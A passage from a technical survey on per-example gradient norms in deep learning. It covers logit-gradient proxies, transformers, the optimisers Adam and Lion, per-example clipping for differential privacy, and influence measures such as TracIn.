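*Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (Katharopoulos and Fleuret, 2018) gives the best-known argument for the logit gradient norm in deep networks. The aim was to sample examples in proportion to gradient norm without calculating it. The argument goes layer by layer. Let x_{l−1} be the input to layer l, and let d_l be the gradient of the loss at that layer's output, before the activation function. The gradient for the layer's weights is the outer product of these two vectors, so its norm is ‖d_l‖‖x_{l−1}‖.

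The vector d_l is δ carried back through all the layers above. Call the matrix that carries it Δ_l, so that d_l = Δ_l δ. It contains the weights of those layers and the slopes of their activation functions. A matrix cannot lengthen a vector by more than its largest singular value, ‖Δ_l‖, and therefore

‖g_l‖ ≤ ‖x_{l−1}‖ · ‖Δ_l‖ · ‖δ‖

Katharopoulos and Fleuret then take the largest value of ‖x_{l−1}‖‖Δ_l‖ over all layers and all examples and call it ρ. With L layers,

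‖g‖ ≤ Lρ‖δ‖

Since L and ρ are the same for every example, ranking examples by this bound is the same as ranking them by ‖δ‖. But ρ is the same only because it is a maximum, so an example whose own factors are far below that maximum has a full gradient norm far below its bound. In the linear case, ρ is 10, the larger of the two feature norms, so the bounds are 3.7 for A and 11.2 for B. A's true norm equals its bound, but B's is a fifth of its bound.

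A valid bound thus ranks examples well only if ‖x_{l−1}‖ and Δ_l vary little between examples. Katharopoulos and Fleuret argue that these vary little because common methods of weight initialisation and activation normalisation make activations similar across examples. They call this a theory and support it with experiments rather than a proof.

It may not hold everywhere. Initialisation controls the size of activations only at the start of training. They also cite batch and layer normalisation. Batch normalisation gives each unit a standard mean and variance over the minibatch, but one image can still have a much longer activation vector than another. Layer normalisation standardises each example's activations separately, so it comes closer to fixing the length of its activation vector. Neither technique directly fixes Δ_l, which depends on which units are active for the example and on how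 δ lines up with the weights above.

### Tests on image classifiers

To test the bound, Katharopoulos and Fleuret trained a wide residual network, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 and drew 1,024 images at random. Every 3,000 updates, they calculated each image's exact gradient norm by running backpropagation on a batch of one. They then converted the exact norms, the bound and the loss into sampling probabilities. Over 16,384 points (1,024 images at 16 checkpoints), the sum of squared errors relative to the exact-norm probabilities was 0.002 for the bound and 0.017 for the loss.

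These totals look small because the probabilities are small. If the probabilities at each checkpoint sum to one, the average is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A total squared error of 0.002 then means a typical error of about 0.00035 per image, roughly a third of the average probability. For the loss, the typical error is about as large as the average probability. Katharopoulos and Fleuret call the bound "almost perfectly correlated" with the gradient norm, and sampling by either reduced the noise in the minibatch gradient by nearly the same amount. The bound is accurate enough for sampling, where moderate errors in the probabilities do little harm, but its errors are more likely to cause mistakes in a method that deletes every example below a cutoff.

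The loss tracked the exact norm only where gradients were very small, probably in part because the loss, unlike the logit gradient, has no upper limit.

Kutsuna (2025) compared the logit gradient norm with the full gradient norm in *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training*. He trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. After 5,000 and 25,000 training steps, he calculated both norms for 500 random training examples. He describes the relationship in the scatter plots as clearly proportional but gives no correlation coefficient.

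Kutsuna also estimated the variance of the minibatch gradient from logit gradients and from full gradients. The two estimates were linearly related but had very different scales. Ratios of such variances agreed much better, because the unknown scale cancels. One such ratio is the effective minibatch size, the number of uniformly drawn examples that would give equally low noise. The logit gradients overestimated it slightly. A method that uses only ratios or relative weights can therefore work even if c is unknown, provided that c is about the same for every example.

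How well the logit gradient norm tracks the full norm also depends on the training step. An untrained network predicts about 1/K for every class, so ‖δ‖ starts at about √(1 − 1/K) for every example. At that point, nearly all the variation in the full norm comes from J, and the logit gradient norm barely distinguishes between examples. Later in training, ‖δ‖ ranges from near zero on easy examples to above 1 on hard ones, and this variation can outweigh moderate differences between Jacobians. Kutsuna's earlier checkpoint comes after about ten passes through the data, so his plots do not cover the period when the proxy should be least accurate.

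Both networks are very small by current standards. LeNet5 has a little over 60,000 parameters and the wide residual network has about 1.5 million. DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion, about a million times as many as the wide residual network. Kutsuna also used logit gradients with larger networks, including one for chest X-rays, but compared them with full gradients only on LeNet5.

The number of classes may matter more than the number of parameters. LeNet5 normally has 84 features feeding its 10 logits, and the wide residual network has 128 feeding its 100. A last layer with more features than classes can pass all of δ back to the layers below, but a language model's last layer cannot, because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the layer has features.

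### Transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a sequence of tokens through a stack of identical blocks. The last layer, or head, is a linear classifier over the vocabulary, and the blocks beneath it form the backbone. If the head and the backbone share no parameters, JJᵀ for the prediction of one token splits into two parts:

JJᵀ = ‖h‖²I + WMWᵀ

Here W is the head's weight matrix, and M describes how strongly the backbone's parameters can move the features in h.

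The head's part, ‖h‖²I, satisfies the condition if all tokens have the same feature norm. Li and colleagues point out that modern language models come close to this. RMSNorm rescales the D features just before the head so that their root mean square is about 1, which gives h a length of about √D. Models usually then multiply each feature by a learned factor, so the length can still vary somewhat.

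Li and colleagues assume that the backbone propagates gradients isotropically, meaning equally in every direction. They call this assumption standard and do not measure whether it holds. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, training stayed stable when they estimated gradient size with the logit gradient norm, but collapsed early when they used response length. This is evidence that the logit gradient norm works better than length for their purpose, but they did not compare either estimate with exact norms.

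Strict isotropy is impossible in the backbone of an ordinary language model. The matrix WMWᵀ has a rank of at most D, the number of features, so with a vocabulary of V tokens it sends at least V − D perpendicular directions to zero. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained one model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and 4,096 features, which gives at least 45,056 such directions. A logit gradient in one of these directions would change the head but not the backbone.

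Godey and Artzi measured how much of the logit gradient falls in such directions, using 10,000 web documents and pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. The part that cannot pass back through the head had 95–99% of the full logit gradient's norm. The surviving part has more than the remaining 1–5%, because the squared norms of perpendicular parts add up. It has 31% of the norm when the lost part has 95%, and 14% when the lost part has 99%. This is consistent with the cosine similarities they found between the original gradient and the surviving part, which were mostly 0.1 to 0.3. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the lost share of the norm and the cosine similarity both stayed nearly constant throughout training.

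The backbone therefore violates the sufficient condition by a wide margin. The norms could still track each other if, for every token, the head passed back about the same share of δ and the backbone scaled the result by a similar factor. Godey and Artzi report aggregate figures for each model, which don't show how much the share varies from token to token.

*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) directly checks another easily computed proxy on transformers. This proxy estimates destructive interference, the extent to which different gradients cancel when added. Exact per-token gradients require one backward pass for each token, about 1,000 times the usual computation, so the check covered only models of up to 144 million parameters. The proxy followed the true measure's general course during training but consistently underestimated it. The logit gradient norm could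 behave in the same way, which would matter little for ranking examples if the error affected them all equally.

The head can also make the proxy look more accurate than it is. With 4,096 features, ‖h‖ is about 64, so a token with a ‖δ‖ of 1 has a gradient norm of about 64 in the head alone. If the backbone's gradient norm is much smaller than this, the logit gradient norm will track the full norm even if it ranks the backbone's gradients poorly. Fine-tuning methods that freeze the head remove the part of the gradient that the proxy tracks best.

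### Sequences and length

A training example for a language model is usually a whole sequence, with a separate logit gradient δ_t for each token. The sequence's gradient is the sum or average of the token gradients, and its norm depends on how far they cancel. For the head, the squared norm of the summed gradient is

Σ_t Σ_s (δ_t · δ_s)(h_t · h_s)

The terms with t = s are the squared gradient norms of the individual tokens. The other terms can be positive or negative. Suppose a text has "heads" after a certain phrase in one place and "tails" after the same phrase in another, and the model gives each word a probability of 0.5 both times. If the features are also the same, the two token gradients are equal and opposite. Each logit gradient has a length of 0.71, but the two token gradients sum to zero, so together they do not change the output head.

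Several groups have found that the gradient norm, averaged over tokens, shrinks as sequences get longer. *LESS* (2024), which presents a method for selecting instruction-tuning data, found that selecting by raw gradients favoured short sequences and produced worse models than selecting by normalised gradients. *LearnAlign* (2025) reports the same inverse relationship in reinforcement learning. In *In Good GRACEs* (2025), the norm falls roughly as 1/log T for a text of T tokens, so going from 100 tokens to 1,000 would shrink it by a third.

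The cause of this decline determines whether it harms the proxy. *LESS* models each token's gradient as a part common to the whole sequence plus independent noise, and averaging over more tokens cancels more of the noise. This cancellation does not lower the average of the ‖δ_t‖, so the proxy would overrate long sequences relative to short ones. *In Good GRACEs* suggests that long texts contain a larger fraction of unimportant tokens, which add little to the gradient. If the model already predicts those tokens well, their logit gradients are small too, and the proxy falls along with the full norm. Pure independent noise would shrink the norm by about two thirds between 100 and 1,000 tokens, twice the decline that 1/log T implies, so noise cancellation cannot by itself explain the decline.

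### Exact norms from one backward pass

Checking the proxy requires exact norms for at least some examples. The simplest way to get them is to run backpropagation on one example at a time, which is practical for a few hundred examples. For larger samples, *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) shows how to get every example's norm from a single backward pass over the minibatch.

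His method uses the outer product from the layer-by-layer bound. Backpropagation already calculates d_l for each example on its way to the summed weight gradient, and the forward pass has already calculated x_{l−1}. Therefore

‖g‖² = Σ_l ‖d_l‖² · ‖x_{l−1}‖²

and there is no need to construct the weight gradient of any single example. Katharopoulos and Fleuret's bound replaces ‖d_l‖ with something larger, whereas Goodfellow's formula keeps its actual value. Biases count as weights on an extra input that always equals 1.

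For m examples and n layers of p units each, backpropagation takes on the order of mnp² operations, and computing the norms adds only about mnp. Processing examples one at a time instead roughly doubles the number of operations in theory, but is far slower in practice because it loses the parallel processing that makes minibatches efficient.

The formula is exact for layers that use their weights once per example. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, and a convolutional layer applies them at every position in the image, so each example's gradient is a sum of outer products. Adding up the squared norms of the separate positions would ignore the cancellation between them. The correct squared norm for a layer is the same kind of double sum as for the head:

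‖g_l‖² = Σ_t Σ_s (x_t · x_s)(d_t · d_s)

This method compares all pairs of positions, so its memory use grows with the square of the sequence length T. Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* that it saves memory traffic only when 2T² is less than the number of weights in the layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the limit is about 2,900 tokens.

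For longer sequences, Gray and colleagues construct each example's weight gradient explicitly, take its norm, and then sum the gradients to get the usual update. The extra arithmetic, as a share of training compute, does not depend on sequence length, but the method must move large intermediate arrays in and out of memory. They used it to record per-example norms in every layer of a 111-million-parameter language model throughout training, which suggests that a check at this scale is practical.

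### Checking the proxy on a particular network

A check along the lines of the published tests needs only a few hundred examples:

1. Draw the examples at random from the data that the proxy is meant to rank, and save checkpoints from early, middle and late in training.
2. Decide which parameters count. If fine-tuning will freeze the head, leave it out of the full norm. Otherwise, record the head and the backbone separately.
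3. Switch off dropout, which disables random units during training, or use the same random choices for both norms. Batch normalisation should use fixed statistics, since otherwise each example's loss depends on the others in its batch.
4. Calculate ‖δ‖, ‖δ‖‖h‖ and the exact ‖g‖ for every example. If the code averages the loss over B examples, multiply the squared norms by B². Compare a few of the results with backpropagation on a batch of one.
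5. Calculate the rank correlation between each proxy and the exact norm, separately for each checkpoint.

Dropout can make the gradient norm very noisy. In Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2017), *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training*, the exact gradient norm of a small digit classifier was so sensitive to dropout that sampling by it worked slightly worse than sampling by the loss. Sampling by the gradient norm was also more than 100 times slower.

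Rank correlation, which compares only the order of examples, suits sampling and pruning better than a correlation between the raw values. Pooling checkpoints would inflate the rank correlation, because both norms usually shrink as the network learns, even if neither ranks the examples within a checkpoint correctly. A high correlation over the whole sample can also arise mostly because both norms separate easy examples from hard ones. If the goal is to select the top tenth, it is better to count how many examples both norms place there.

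The most informative plot is of the ratio ‖g‖/‖δ‖, which is how far J stretched each example's logit gradient. If this ratio varies by a factor of two while ‖δ‖ varies by a factor of a hundred, the order will mostly survive. If the two vary by similar amounts, it will not. Plotting the ratio against properties of the examples helps to find the cause:

- A ratio that rises with ‖h‖ points to the problem in A and B, and ‖δ‖‖h‖ should do better than ‖δ‖.
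- A ratio that falls with sequence length suggests that token gradients are cancelling. Comparing only sequences of similar length, or fitting a correction for length, may help.
- A low ratio for certain pairs of confused classes suggests that their logits respond to the same parameters, as with the cat and the dog.
- A low ratio for examples with many saturated units means that little of δ reaches the lower layers. A sigmoid unit has a slope of 0.25 at an input of 0 and about 0.0025 at an input of 6, so it can shrink the gradient passing through it a hundredfold. A ReLU unit, which outputs zero for any negative input, then blocks the gradient completely.

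If none of these corrections is enough, the gradient norms of the normalisation layers are another candidate to stand in for the full gradient norm in transformers. Gray and colleagues calculated these norms for each example without slowing training, and found that these layers alone predict the whole model's gradient noise scale well. The noise scale measures how much the examples' gradients differ relative to their average. It describes a batch as a whole, so using these norms to rank individual examples would need the same check against exact norms.

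## From an example's gradient to its share of the update

An example's gradient norm, even when exact, is only the length of its term in the batch sum. How far that example moves the weights also depends on the other terms and on how the optimiser turns the sum into an update.

### Cancellation within a batch

The gradients of whole examples can cancel, just as those of the "heads" and "tails" tokens did. Suppose two copies of the same photograph are labelled "cat" and "dog", and a two-class network gives each class a probability of 0.5. The logit gradients are equal and opposite, and the copies share a Jacobian, so their full gradients cancel exactly in any network. The logit gradients each have length 0.71. If J stretches them tenfold, each copy has a gradient norm of 7.1, yet an SGD step on the pair does not change the weights. If the network instead gave "cat" a probability of 0.8, the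 logit gradients would sum to (0.6, −0.6), and the step would push the prediction back towards 0.5. Training therefore keeps the pair at a point where both gradients are large. Individual gradients can also be large at any minimum of the average loss, because only their sum has to be zero.

Natural data contains milder versions of this pair, as Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) found in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set for each step, and picked out the images whose loss had just risen or fallen most. These images formed opposing groups, such as planes and other objects against a blue sky. A step that ties sky more closely to "plane" lowers the loss on the first group and raises it on the second by a similar amount. Images in such groups had much larger gradient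 norms than random ones. These large gradients cancelled on average, but they still made training unstable. The network overshot the balance between the groups by growing amounts, and the two groups' losses alternately rose and fell until the overall loss spiked.

*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* measures cancellation at a single parameter as

D = 1 − |Σᵢ gᵢ| / Σᵢ |gᵢ|

where gᵢ is example i's gradient for that parameter. D is 0 if all the examples push the same way and 1 if they cancel completely. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 leaves only a tenth of the previous push. In language models with 14 to 472 million parameters, cancellation between tokens was already high at the start and peaked when the loss curve flattened, early in training. The same formula applied to changes in the tokens' losses rose from 0.5 to 0.95 over that period, which by itself makes the average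 improvement ten times smaller. The typical size of a token's change fell only from 0.75 to 0.5. Most of the slowdown therefore came from gains on some tokens offsetting losses on others.

How much the gradients cancel depends on the network as well as the data. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), networks pretrained on language had well-aligned gradients from the first step of training on time series. Randomly initialised networks had almost no gradient alignment until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, when their loss began to fall.

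### Projection on the batch gradient

Call the sum of the batch's gradients G. An example's share of the resulting movement is its projection on G, divided by the length of G:

sᵢ = gᵢ · G / ‖G‖² = (‖gᵢ‖ / ‖G‖) cos φᵢ

where φᵢ is the angle between gᵢ and G. The shares in a batch sum to one. A negative share means that the example pulled against the step, and an example at right angles to G has a share of zero however long its gradient is. If G is zero, as with the two photographs, there is no movement to divide.

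Writing out G shows where the norm comes in:

gᵢ · G = ‖gᵢ‖² + Σ_{j≠i} gᵢ · gⱼ

If all the gradients are perpendicular, only the first term remains, and ranking by share is the same as ranking by norm. Otherwise the two rankings can differ. In the running example, the dot product of the two gradients is (δ_A · δ_B)(h_A · h_B), and δ_A · δ_B is 0.42. The table varies only the angle between the feature vectors h_A and h_B, so the gradient norms stay at 3.7 for A and 2.2 for B.

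| Direction of the features | Share of A | Share of B | Length of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 62.5% | 37.5% | 6.0 |
| Perpendicular | 73.5% | 26.5% | 4.4 |
| Opposite | 250% | −150% | 1.5 |

In a batch of b examples, each example's share of the update has one norm term and b − 1 interaction terms. If the gradients have a common direction, the interaction terms add up as the batch grows, and the share comes to depend mainly on how well the example's gradient aligns with the others.

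One can compute the shares without a separate gradient for each example. The dot product gᵢ · G is the rate at which example i's loss changes as the parameters move along G, so one can shift the parameters slightly in that direction and record how much each loss changes. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* uses this method along the optimiser's actual step.

### How Adam rescales gradients

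Under plain SGD, the batch gradient reaches the weights unchanged except for the learning rate. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, keeps two running averages for every parameter:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here g is the batch gradient for that parameter and α is the learning rate. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. The defaults are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Since √v̂ is the typical size of the parameter's recent gradients, Adam in effect divides each gradient by that size.

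If a network has two parameters and a batch has two examples with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 0.01), SGD moves the first parameter a hundred times as far as the second. On Adam's first step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals |g|, so both parameters move by the learning rate, α. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) derives the same result for a full-size model, where the first step is the learning rate times the sign of each gradient entry. If the same two gradients recur at every step, the two parameters continue to move equally far.

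However, Adam evens out update sizes across parameters, so it evens out the examples' contributions only when they use different parameters. If the second gradient were (0.01, 0) instead, both examples would contribute to the first parameter's update. Adam would rescale the sum of their gradients, and the first example would still account for 100/101 of that sum.

Rare tokens in a language model come close to having separate parameters. Each token has its own row of weights in the output head, and a rare token's row receives large gradients only from the few examples where that token is the target. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 model and found that SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam improved on tokens of every frequency. They reproduced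 the gap with images by adding about 10,000 artificial classes of five images each to a set of handwritten digits. Gradient descent hardly learned the new classes, which made up half of the data, while Adam made progress on both halves.

For Adam, the norm of the gradient after dividing each entry by √v̂ + ε is therefore a better measure than the raw norm. Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) use this rescaled gradient in *OptiSelect* to score pretraining data, holding v fixed while they compare candidates. This is an approximation, because an example's own gradient also enters v. With β₂ = 0.999 the current batch has a weight of only 0.001 in v, so the error is usually small unless the gradient is an outlier. Suppose a parameter's gradients usually have a size of about 1 and one batch produces 100. Then v jumps from 1 to about 11, which makes later steps on that parameter 3.3 times shorter,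 and the excess in v takes about 700 steps to halve. By Kingma and Ba's bound, no gradient can move a parameter by more than about 3.2α in one step at the default settings, so a very large gradient can affect training more by shortening later steps than through its own immediate effect.

*Dissecting Adam* (Balles and Hennig, 2017) separates the direction of the step, given by the gradient's sign, from its size, which depends on how much the gradient varies relative to its average. A gradient that alternates between +1 and −1 leaves m near zero and v at 1, so the parameter hardly moves, while a steady gradient of 0.01 moves it by the full α at every step. When successive batches produce conflicting gradients, an example's effect therefore shrinks, much as it does when gradients cancel within one batch.

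Studies of how training examples affect validation loss indicate how much the choice of optimiser matters. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, scored examples by retraining on random subsets and found a correlation of only 0.06 between their scores under SGD and under Adam. Some of that disagreement must arise because the two optimisers produce different networks. Within a single Adam run, scores that assumed SGD had a correlation of 0.84 with the true effects of one step, though errors may build up over more steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed single examples from single steps of GPT-2 training and followed the effect to the end of the run. At one learning rate, predictions that assumed SGD had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the results, while predictions that modelled AdamW,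 a common variant of Adam, reached 0.83.

### Momentum

The average m is Adam's momentum. With β₁ = 0.9, an example's gradient enters m with a weight of 0.1, which falls to 0.09 at the next step and 0.081 at the one after. These weights sum to 1, and just over half falls within the first seven steps. Once training is under way, earlier batches make up nine tenths of the weight in m, so a step can go in the opposite direction to the one the current batch alone would produce.

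SGD with momentum also spreads an example's contribution over later steps, but the contribution stays proportional to the gradient, so examples keep their relative weights. Adam divides the contribution at each step by the current √v̂, so two equal gradients from different stages of training can move the parameters by different total amounts.

In optimisers that use only signs, momentum can completely hide an example's effect on the update. Lion moves each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of βm + (1 − β)g. If the momentum m is 1 and β is 0.9, a gradient g of 5 produces the same step as a gradient of −5, and only a gradient below −9 reverses it. Fan and colleagues proved that as momentum comes to dominate, the differences between examples' scores shrink exponentially, leaving a data-selection method little basis for choosing between examples.

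### Multiplying every gradient by a constant

If every gradient in training is c times as large, m̂ and √v̂ both grow by a factor of c. Kingma and Ba point out that these factors cancel when ε is zero. Doubling the loss therefore leaves Adam's steps almost unchanged, while it doubles SGD's. Including or omitting the factor of ½ in squared error likewise makes no practical difference under Adam. The relative weights of examples still matter, because doubling one example's gradient changes its share of the combined gradient that Adam rescales.

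*Unit Scaling* (2023) adds the condition that the factor must stay the same at every step. If all gradients suddenly doubled halfway through training, m would adjust within a few dozen steps but v would take a thousand or more, so for a while Adam's steps would be nearly twice as long.

The other exception is ε. When ε is 10⁻⁸, a parameter whose gradients have a typical size of 10⁻⁸ takes half the step it would take without ε. Rare tokens are the most likely to be affected, but this arithmetic alone predicts the effect badly. Kyo (2026), in *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε*, raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ and tracked the output row of a token that occurs four times in the training text. The row kept 8.9 to 11.4 times as much of its movement as Kyo had predicted by reusing the original run's gradients. The prediction was wrong because smaller steps change the later gradients.

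### Clipping the batch and clipping each example

Clipping shortens a gradient to a maximum length C if it is longer than that and otherwise leaves it alone. (In reinforcement learning, "clipping" can also mean limiting probability ratios, a separate operation.) In ordinary training it usually suffices to clip the averaged batch gradient, as *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) notes. Private training clips each example's gradient before averaging:

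gᵢ → gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C)

The difference shows in a batch of three examples with C = 1.

| Example | Gradient | Share, unclipped or batch clipped | Gradient after per-example clipping | Share after per-example clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (12, 0) | 94% | (1, 0) | 20% |
| Q | (0, 2) | 4% | (0, 1) | 40% |
| R | (0, 1) | 2% | (0, 1) | 40% |

The average gradient is (4, 1), with a length of 4.1. Clipping it to length 1 gives (0.97, 0.24), which has the same direction, and shrinks every example's term to 24% of its former size. The examples' weights relative to each other don't change, so P still dominates. But Q and R contribute about three quarters less to the update compared with examples in other batches, only because they were drawn in the same batch as P.

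Per-example clipping multiplies P's gradient by 1/12, Q's by 1/2 and R's by 1. The average gradient becomes (0.33, 0.67), so the step now mainly changes the second parameter, which it barely changed before clipping.

Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the presence of any one record makes little difference to which trained model comes out, needs this cap. Training achieves the guarantee by adding random noise to the batch gradient. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) explains that without a cap, one record could change the batch gradient so much that the noise needed to hide it would make training useless. The method now works for pretraining too. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a language model with 1 billion parameters trained this way from start to finish.

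The cap also changes what the network learns. Suppose a model has a single parameter x and three examples with losses ½(x − t)², where the targets t are 0, 0 and 9. The average loss is lowest at x = 3, where the gradients are 3, 3 and −6 and sum to zero. Clipping them to a length of 1 gives 1, 1 and −1, which no longer cancel, so training moves x down to 0.5, where the clipped gradients sum to zero. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) gives examples in which this bias prevents training from reaching the optimum. Clipping can also affect what a model memorises, so *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) includes training runs with clipping but no noise, to separate its effect from that of the noise.

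### Movement towards the final weights

Later training may undo a batch update. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) therefore define an example's influence as the amount by which its part of the update reduces the squared distance to the final weights θ*. They call the measure task-agnostic because it needs no test set.

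Let Δₖ = −ηgₖ be example k's part of an SGD update at weights θ. Its score is

2Δₖ · (θ* − θ) − ‖Δₖ‖² − Σ_{j≠k} Δₖ · Δⱼ

The first term measures how well the example's step aligns with the remaining path to the final weights. The second penalizes the length of that step. The third accounts for the step's interactions with the rest of the batch, and lowers the score of an example that repeats what others contribute. The scores in a batch add up to the exact reduction in squared distance to the final weights.

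**A large gradient norm can therefore lower an example's score.** Suppose the remaining distance is 10, the cosine between Δₖ and the remaining path is 0.1, and the interactions are zero. A step of length 1 scores 2 − 1 = 1, a step of length 2 scores 4 − 4 = 0, and a step of length 3 scores 6 − 9 = −3. If the step is perpendicular to the path, lengthening it always lowers the score. Nishida and colleagues connect this penalty on length to mislabeled examples, which tend to have large gradients and so receive lower scores.

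They applied the measure to 18 training runs of Pythia and PolyPythia, families of openly released language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The Pythia models saw 300 billion tokens of text, and each run has 154 saved checkpoints. An example is a sequence of 2,048 tokens. Since most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the published scores use an approximation that treats the whole interval's movement as if it were the batch update. With θ_c and θ_c′ as the weights at the two ends of the interval, it simplifies to

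Δₖ · [(θ* − θ_c) + (θ* − θ_c′)]

The approximate score is proportional to the gradient, so it has no separate penalty for the gradient's norm. A large norm now lowers the score only if the example points away from the final weights, because it makes a negative score more negative. On the smallest model, the approximation's rank correlation with the exact score was 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late.

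In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average score peaked at about step 40,000 of 143,000. Examples with negative scores made up at most about 1% of the sample for most of the first 70,000 steps and 8–10% near the end. Texts that a larger model predicted poorly contributed more than easy ones in the middle of training, but about the same at the start and end. Science and computing texts were common among the lowest 5% of scores in the first half of training, and literature became more common there later. The models with 410 million parameters or more shared this pattern, but in the two smallest, science and computing texts made up a growing share of the lowest scores towards the end. The highest 5% of scores showed no single trend across the six model sizes.

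The ranking depends heavily on the chosen endpoint. Replacing the final weights with those from step 140,000 gave almost the same order, but the rank correlation with the original scores was −0.17 for step 70,000 and −0.55 for step 30,000. An example that moves the network towards its weights at step 30,000 therefore often moves it away from its final weights.

The scores also assume SGD, although the models were trained with an adaptive optimiser. Such an optimiser rescales each parameter's gradient, which could change both the alignment and the length of an example's gradient, so the shift from literature to science may partly reflect which parameters have large raw gradients at each stage. Nishida and colleagues did not retrain with different mixtures of data, so it is still unknown whether adding science texts later in training would produce a better model.

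## Gradient norm compared with data attribution and data valuation

An example can move the weights a long way without much changing how well the model performs. Data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if someone removed or reweighted particular training examples. Data valuation scores each training example by its contribution to a chosen measure of performance, such as accuracy on a test set. Replacing either with a gradient norm would usually save a lot of computation. The main theoretical argument for this substitution is a lemma by Paul and colleagues.

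### The influence lemma

The lemma treats training as a continuous movement of the parameters, driven by the sum of the examples' gradients:

dθ/dt = −η Σᵢ gᵢ

Take any other example and call its full gradient g′. By the chain rule, its loss falls at the rate

R = −g′ · dθ/dt = η Σᵢ g′ · gᵢ

Removing example j, with the parameters where they are, deletes one term from the sum. The rate changes by η g′ · g_j, and a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

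|R − R₋ⱼ| = η |g′ · g_j| ≤ (η‖g′‖) · ‖g_j‖

where R₋ⱼ is the rate without example j. The bracket is the lemma's constant c. It depends on the learning rate and the other example, but not on j.

A short g_j therefore guarantees little influence at that moment, but a long one may also have little influence if it is nearly perpendicular to g′. Two random directions in a million-parameter space typically have a cosine of about 0.001, which would make the bound a thousand times larger than the actual effect. The gradients of real examples have more in common than random directions, but the bound can still be very loose.

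The proof also assumes that removing an example leaves the step size for the others unchanged. If the training code averages over the remaining b − 1 examples, removing even an example with a zero gradient makes the step longer by a factor of b/(b − 1). The lemma covers only one moment of training. Paul and colleagues extend it to many steps, but only for a simplified network with a single output and a constant Jacobian. In that case, examples that the network learns quickly have smaller gradient norms on average.

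### Equal norms, opposite effects

The linear classifier with three classes shows what the norm leaves out. Suppose the training set has two copies of a photograph, C with label 1 and D with label 2, and the classifier predicts (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for both. Then

δ_C = (−0.6, 0.4, 0.2)

δ_D = (0.4, −0.6, 0.2)

Both logit gradients have a length of 0.75. If the photograph's feature vector has a length of 2, both full gradients have a length of 1.5, so no score based on the norm can separate C from D.

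Suppose a test image has label 1 and a prediction of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Its features also have a length of 2, and their dot product with the photograph's features is 3. A small step on a training example lowers the test loss by about η(δ · δ′)(h · h′). The table gives this drop for C and D and the limit from the lemma. A negative drop means the loss rises.

| Test image | Drop in loss due to C | Drop in loss due to D | Limit for both |
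|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 1.38η | −1.02η | 1.85η |
| Same image, label 2 | −1.62η | 1.98η | 2.64η |
| Label 1, features perpendicular to the photograph's | 0 | 0 | 1.85η |

C helps with the first test image and D harms it. If the test label is changed to 2, C harms and D helps. If the test image's features are perpendicular to those of C and D, neither has an effect. A gradient norm is never negative and doesn't depend on a test example, so it can't distinguish help from harm or show which test examples are affected.

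### TracIn and self-influence

TracIn, the method that Garima and colleagues introduced, supplies both. It builds up its score in three stages:

1. Whenever a training step uses the example, record how far the loss on the test example drops. The example's ideal influence is the sum of these drops. If every step uses a single example, the ideal influences of all training examples add up to the total drop in the test loss during training.
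2. Replace each drop with its first-order estimate, η g′ · g, or (η/b) g′ · g for a minibatch.
3. Replace the full list of steps with a few saved checkpoints, on the assumption that training visits each example once between checkpoints.

The practical formula is

TracIn = Σ_k η_k g′(θ_k) · g(θ_k)

where θ_k are the parameters at checkpoint k. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

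The score estimates how much the training steps that used an example lowered the test loss in one particular run, not what would have happened without the example. Computing it requires one gradient per example at every checkpoint, and each full gradient takes as much memory as a copy of the network. Garima and colleagues therefore often use only the last layer's gradients, or compress the gradients with random projections, which roughly preserve dot products.

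Each term in the sum equals ‖g′‖ ‖g‖ times the cosine of the angle between the gradients. A training example with a large gradient can therefore rank at the top for many test examples even when the cosine is modest. Garima and colleagues noticed that misclassified training examples were strong proponents or opponents of many test examples, and filtered them out before looking for patterns in text and photographs. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) also describes outliers with very large gradients as a source of overestimated influence.

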